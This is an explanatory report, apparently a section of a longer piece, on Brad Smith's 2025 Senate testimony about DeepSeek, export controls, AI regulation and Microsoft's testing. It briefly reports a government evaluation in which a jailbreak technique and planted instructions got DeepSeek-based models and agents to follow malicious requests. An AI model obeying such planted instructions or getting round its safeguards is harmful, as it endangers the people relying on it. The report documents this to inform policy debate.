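The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model in January 2025, when its app briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads. Cruz asked whether DeepSeek's rise was a seismic event, no great matter or something in between. Altman said it was "not a huge deal", while Su and Smith chose "somewhere in between". Smith said Microsoft had already been following DeepSeek as one of several promising Chinese startups. He was struck that almost all of its 200 or so employees were no more than four years out of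 university, and he remarked that constraints encourage innovation. He did not say whether chip controls, which are one such constraint, had made DeepSeek more efficient.

Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked Smith how the United States should treat models from adversary countries. Smith distinguished DeepSeek's app from its model. Microsoft barred its employees from using the app and kept it out of its app store, because the app could send data to China and produce content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to use and alter, and Smith said Microsoft had been able to analyze it and "change the code in the model" to remove harmful side effects.

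The word "code" is misleading here because R1 consists mainly of hundreds of billions of weights, none of which is an instruction to avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers change such behavior by training the model further on examples of the answers they want, which shifts the weights slightly. A company can keep users' data out of China without changing the model by running it on its own servers.

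In April 2025, Microsoft published MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Microsoft said it used about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics that the original tended to avoid, and about 110,000 safety examples from a public collection. It reported that the new version responded to 99.3 percent of test prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times the original's rate, which implies that the original responded to about 45 percent. It also reported less harmful content and no loss of reasoning ability.

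These results show that retraining can remove most refusals, but some answers may still have been inaccurate, and Microsoft warned that the model might keep some of the original's biases. Microsoft had offered DeepSeek's original R1 on Azure since January, after running its own safety tests and before the retrained version existed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found more serious weaknesses. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with. CAISI did not test MAI-DS-R1,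 and Microsoft's published results did not cover planted instructions, so it is unclear how much the retraining would help with either problem.

In his written answer to Rosen, Smith said there was "a clear demand for this technology" and that people should use it in a trusted, safe environment. For sensitive data or high-risk uses, he recommended security reviews and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. He also encouraged customers to run their own evaluations. Rosen had asked what Congress could do to protect Americans from such models, but Smith proposed no law. His advice is sensible for a large company with a security team, but a small business is unlikely to test a model this thoroughly. Microsoft also earns money when customers run DeepSeek's models on Azure.

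### After the hearing

On 13 May 2025, five days after the hearing and two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The department told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. This removed the caps, as Smith had wanted, but it also removed the rule's qualitative standards. The administration then negotiated with individual countries and companies instead of quickly issuing another global rule. In July, President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, which closely matched Smith's idea of exporting the whole AI tech stack.

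The new approach soon helped Microsoft in the Gulf. In November 2025 Smith wrote that the Biden administration had let the company ship the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. The old rule's cap is usually estimated at 50,000 H100 chips per country. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's processing performance, so Microsoft's total was roughly half of what the rule would have allowed the whole UAE. Also in November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips each. Either purchase would have exceeded a basic Tier Two cap.

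The administration also loosened its controls on China itself, which Smith had not asked for. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The rule that followed in January 2026 brought back a quantitative cap in another form, limiting sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

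In November 2025 Microsoft supported a tougher approach in Congress, the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft stood to gain as one of the largest of those buyers, while Nvidia opposed the bill. Congress left it out of that year's defense act.

Meanwhile Chinese AI was spreading, as Smith had feared, though by a different route. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba, 43 percent in Russia, 18 percent in Ethiopia and 17 percent in Zimbabwe. The Belarusian, Cuban and Russian figures are high partly because American companies do not offer their leading chatbots there. The African figures are more troubling for Smith's strategy, because DeepSeek won those users with a free app and an open model, without first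 building data centers, and looser rules for American chip exports would do little to counter that.

In May 2025 Smith told the Senate that the United States was narrowly ahead and that China's subsidies would struggle to match American private investment. By January 2026 he was more pessimistic. He told the *Financial Times* that Chinese companies were outpacing American ones outside the West, helped by competitive open models and subsidies that let them charge less. He thought private capital alone would not be enough to compete with them in Africa, and he called for development banks to help pay for data centers and electricity.

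## What did he say about safety and regulation?

Smith opposed requiring companies to get government permission before releasing an AI system. He preferred voluntary technical standards, and light federal rules instead of different rules in each state. He said most of this in answer to senators' questions. His prepared statement has no section on safety or regulating AI in the United States, and it treats responsibility mainly as a condition of selling abroad, where people "will use American AI only if they can trust it".

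How much Smith said about safety and regulation therefore depended on what senators asked him. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, for instance, sent Sam Altman a written question about AI's ability to persuade people, but asked Smith only about the fiber-optic links between data centers.

### Permission or review?

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed, saying the country had to be "very careful" to avoid such requirements, including at the state level, because they would slow innovation.

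Cruz's examples did not fit his question well. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but Cruz described the bill as "overwhelmingly defeated" and compared it to a motor vehicle department for AI models. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a written safety plan and hire auditors, but not to get a license. The European Union's AI Act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. Senator Brian Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval. Smith was rejecting a policy that few people in the room supported, though he had supported it himself 20 months earlier.

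At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether Smith supported a 10-year "learning period" in which states could not regulate AI comprehensively, or some other form of federal preemption of state law. Smith said yes, but added that many details needed work. He wanted the federal government to be able to lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews".

Smith's support for review before release is consistent with his opposition to prior approval if the review informs a company's decision without controlling it. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June and gives a federal laboratory access on 1 May. If the law requires approval and the laboratory has not finished by 1 June, the company has to wait. If it requires only a review, the laboratory reports what it has found and the company decides whether to release the model.

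The government already worked in the second way. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. Microsoft made a similar agreement in May 2026 with the institute's successor, CAISI. Smith did not say what should happen if a review found a serious danger and the company still wanted to release the model. The two policies differ most in that case.

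### The fight over state laws

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have barred states for 10 years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Smith would have got the pause he wanted but not the federal leadership, because the bill didn't create federal rules to replace the state laws.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a pause on state AI laws. But Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, publicly argued that month that guidance and regulation can help the field advance faster. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

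Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that differing state rules would raise companies' costs. Altman told the committee that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave worried about building a data center in a state that later passed laws limiting its use. Opponents object that states were passing AI laws while Congress mostly was not, so a decade-long pause on state laws could leave many uses of AI without specific rules.

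Smith's own account of privacy law supports that objection. He told Senator Todd Young that the United States had never adopted a national privacy law, while Europe had done so twice. Most American companies of any size now follow the European rules at home because it is more efficient. He concluded that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". He suggested starting with Cruz's lightweight approach and winning other countries' support for it. By the same reasoning, if Congress blocked state laws and passed nothing itself, American AI companies could end up following European rules.

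States continued to pass AI laws. In September 2025, California passed one that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Also in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome.

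An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override burdensome state laws. It also advised Congress against creating a new body to regulate AI, though Smith had once wanted one.

### Standards

Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards for AI. Altman said it didn't, though standards could help, and the other three witnesses, including Smith, said yes. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Smith added that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted", and not necessarily where people first create them. He later warned Young against adopting standards before the industry had settled on them.

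This put Smith at odds with Cruz, who said standards were often a "code word for regulations" and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported official guidance. Cruz's suspicion has some basis, because the government can make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business. In 2023, Smith himself suggested requiring companies that bid for certain federal contracts to attest that they followed standards based on NIST's guidance on AI risk.

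In his written answers, Smith told Cantwell that even within the industry there was a "dearth of consensus reference points" on which risks were most likely and how to measure them. He proposed that NIST develop ways of "evaluating evaluations" to make sure they were scientifically valid. This would be useful because a safety test can easily measure the wrong thing. For example, if the test questions were in a model's training data, a good score may reflect only memorized answers.

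Cantwell also asked whether he supported the AI Safety Institute, which had been renamed. Smith said he did and called its work on safety standards and potential risks "crucial for responsible innovation". He told Senator Jacky Rosen that voluntary cybersecurity standards for advanced models would help build trust, and that the government should base them on NIST's existing frameworks instead of starting again. When Senator Edward Markey asked whether AI needed guardrails to prevent harm, Smith endorsed "thoughtful, risk-based" ones but did not name any that should be law.

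He was more definite about privacy, telling Cantwell that Microsoft had advocated a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005 and would work with her on one. He cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over 10 years. The estimate assumes that all 50 states pass their own laws, but only about 20 had done so.

### How Microsoft tests its products

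Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how Microsoft checked Copilot before releasing it, and which independent teams it brought in. Smith said OpenAI tests the underlying model through its own process, and then the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board reviews it. Microsoft has a second board for its applications, and its red teams test each feature. Microsoft releases the product when the results are satisfactory.

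Microsoft did not always follow this process. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model on Bing users in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had run small tests of it without the board's prior review. The tests took place more than two years before the hearing, and Microsoft may have tightened its procedures since. But they show that a company can bypass a safety board when only it and its partner enforce the review requirement, and that the public may learn of it only if an insider speaks up.

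Every group Smith named belonged to Microsoft or OpenAI. Hickenlooper then asked Altman whether voluntary evaluations by qualified independent experts could help validate the companies' own testing. Altman said external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. Asked if he had anything to add, Smith said "No." He passed up a chance to endorse independent testing, though his answer doesn't mean he opposed it.

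Smith gave his most detailed evidence about testing to Markey, who had asked about hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. Smith's example was Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets customers build AI assistants without programming. Its engineers tried to keep answers grounded in the documents the assistant was supposed to use. They changed the instructions that the model receives with every question, and the pass rate on questions within an assistant's subject rose from 88.6 to 95.7 percent. Citation accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent after further changes.

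At those rates, an assistant answering 1,000 such questions would fail on 43 instead of 114, a reduction of more than 60 percent, but one citation in ten would still be wrong. Smith did not say how many questions the team used or what counted as a pass. His example was also from 2023, while Markey had asked about reports that hallucinations were getting worse in newer, more powerful models.

### Labels, deepfakes and bias

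Schatz asked whether labels on AI-generated material would help consumers. Smith answered, "Generally, yes," and pointed to C2PA, a technical standard that Microsoft helped found. Under C2PA, a camera or AI tool attaches a signed record to a file, stating where the file came from and whether AI was involved. Software can check the signature and detect later tampering. LinkedIn, for example, shows a small "Cr" icon on images and videos that carry a record.

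The system works best for people who want to prove that their material is genuine. Anyone who wants to deceive can take a screenshot, which usually doesn't copy the record, or use a tool that never attaches one, so people can learn little from a missing label.

Smith agreed that some deepfakes, or realistic AI-made imitations of real people, should be regulated by law as well as labeled. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that certain uses "probably should be considered across the line" and be unlawful. He promised to look at a bipartisan bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, but did not endorse it.

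Markey asked whether algorithms could be biased and cause discrimination, and Smith replied, "They can, which is why we test to avoid that outcome." He added in writing that Microsoft audited its models for bias and that people could review and override AI in critical decisions about access to government services. Markey wanted a law requiring companies to find and remove bias before deployment, but Smith took no position on it.

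### What had changed since 2023?

In September 2023 Smith had testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Josh Hawley of Missouri to license high-risk AI. According to the official record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk situations. He compared this prior approval to a driver's license and said that a company could not make an advanced model available "until you pass through that gate".

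In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his prepared statement for that hearing, Smith (2023) also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Developers would have to build in a way to shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly. He compared this to the brake that catches an elevator if its cable fails.

| Issue | September 2023 | May 2025 |
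|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | A license before release | No prior approval, but federal leadership on "pre-release reviews" |
| Oversight | An independent agency with enforcement powers | NIST and CAISI, which work mainly through voluntary standards and testing |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Legally required safety brakes and licensed data centers | Voluntary cybersecurity standards |
| AI-made images and video | Labels that the law could require where the risk of harm is significant | Labels under an industry standard |

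Smith also gave a weaker version of his 2023 position. Microsoft first called for licensing in May 2023, in a policy plan that he introduced in *Governing AI* (2023). He said at the time that the purpose of licensing was to make sure that an agency "is informed of the testing" before a company deploys a powerful model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. This is close to the pre-release review he seemed to favor in 2025, but licensing goes further than notification because an agency can refuse to grant a license.

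Smith's argument about adoption changed less than his policy recommendations. In 2023, he used the argument to support regulation. He told senators that the printing press was invented in Germany but that the Dutch and English made the most of it, and concluded that the countries likely to gain most from AI were those that adopted it rapidly and responsibly.

Reporters noticed the industry's change of tone. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a "notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders, chiefly Altman, who had also called for licensing in 2023. Axios concluded that in Washington "Safety, civil rights and moving slowly are out". Smith still wanted a privacy law, federal testing and limits on deepfakes, so the Axios line is too sweeping a description of him, but it fairly reflects his change in priorities. He had devoted his 2023 statement largely to safety rules and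 his 2025 statement to growth.

No senator at the hearing asked Smith why he had changed his mind about licensing. Altman did explain his own change, saying he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned "more about how the world works." Defenders of the shift can also point to the spread of freely available models. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, had warned at the 2023 hearing that no country controlled a chokepoint in AI development. DeepSeek's success strengthened that argument, because an American license could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its model.

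Critics see self-interest in both positions. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of encouraging fears about AI to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted licenses for powerful models and for the data centers that train and run them. Developers would have had to use a licensed cloud, which would have suited Microsoft because it sells one. By 2025 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, and Microsoft needed permits and export approvals, so it had good reason not to press for licensing.

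Competition from China could reasonably explain why Smith dropped licenses for models, but it does not explain why he didn't mention safety brakes. An American power company could still install a shutdown system regardless of who made its AI. Politics probably explains that omission better.

At the 2023 hearing, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against relying on "half measures" such as audits and ethical principles, because companies have little incentive to give up profits for the public good. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right. Much of what Smith recommended in 2025, especially voluntary standards and companies' own testing, fits Hartzog's description of a half measure.

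### Machines that are better than people

In his opening speech in 2025, Smith asked whether the AI industry was trying to build machines that are better than people or machines that help people become better. He answered, "Emphatically, it is and needs to be the latter." This describes what companies are doing as well as what he thinks they should do. The description was doubtful even then, because OpenAI, Microsoft's closest AI partner, defines its goal in its charter as building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

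The choice is also less clear than Smith made it sound, because a machine can help some people by outperforming others. In June 2025 Microsoft reported that its experimental diagnostic system had solved up to 85.5 percent of a set of difficult medical cases. A group of 21 doctors averaged 20 percent, though they had to work without colleagues, reference books or software. Such a system could do a great deal for patients by outperforming doctors at part of their job.

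In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability in fields such as medicine but remains under human control. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Smith's assurance.

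Microsoft later drafted a code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, *THE Journal* reported in September 2026. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. These rules would make a powerful system safer to use, but a model could follow all of them and still replace a human worker. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.
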